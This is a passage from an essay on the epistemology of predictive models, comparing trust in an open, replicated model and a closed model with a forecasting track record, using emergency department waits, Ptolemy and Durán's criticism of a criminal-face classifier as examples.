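Suppose the resident can consult two models of emergency department waits. Three separate teams have re-implemented the open model and matched its results, but nobody has compared it with real waits. The closed model belongs to a company that keeps its code secret. Every month for 24 months, the company has published a forecast of the next month's average wait, and a public register has kept every one. The forecasts have a skill of 0.6.

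| Use | Which deserves more trust | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting next month's wait with both departments open | The closed model | It has done this well 24 times |
| Working out what follows from stated assumptions | The open model | The matching re-implementations are direct evidence |
| Explaining why waits have risen | The open model, if other evidence supports its assumptions | Outsiders can't see how the closed model reaches its answers |
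| Forecasting the wait after a closure | Neither yet, but the open model is a better starting point | The closed model's record includes no closures, and experts can examine the open model's assumptions |
| Preparing for a rare disaster | Neither | Two ordinary years say little about one, and nobody has tested the open model at all |

Replication is not the main reason to trust a prediction of next month's wait. The closed model may be right for reasons nobody understands, but a patient choosing when to come in doesn't need to know those reasons.

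Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, is less willing to accept accuracy alone. He points out that Ptolemy's model of the heavens predicted accurately although the planets don't move as it describes, and he denies that its predictions had scientific value. That standard is too strict for someone who only wants to know where Mars will appear next month, but it is right for someone who wants to know what would happen if something changed, because a model can match a pattern without representing its cause.

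Durán also warns that developers can manufacture high accuracy by selecting data and tuning a program. One program he discusses sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" faces with a reported accuracy of about 95%. It contained no account of what makes someone a criminal, and Durán doubts that it would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs. A public record of forecasts is much harder to manufacture than a score on data the developers chose. But the company could replace its program without telling anyone, and the record would then describe a model no longer in use. The company could prevent doubt about which version made the forecasts by depositing each one with a third party.

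The open model's supporters could run it on the past 24 months of hospital records and compare the results with the actual waits. This would be weaker evidence than real forecasts, because the outcomes are already known, but it would take little effort. If the records are available and the model has been in use for years, the resident should ask why nobody has run this test.

How much evidence a non-specialist needs also depends on what could go wrong. Schmidt and Blatt give the example of someone who remembers that a bank opens on Saturdays. That memory is enough if being wrong would mean a small fine, but not if it would mean disaster. Similarly, a patient can rely on the closed model to choose a quiet month for a minor complaint. But before the hospital closes a department, its managers should have someone test both models, with the outcomes hidden, on hospitals that have already closed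 one.
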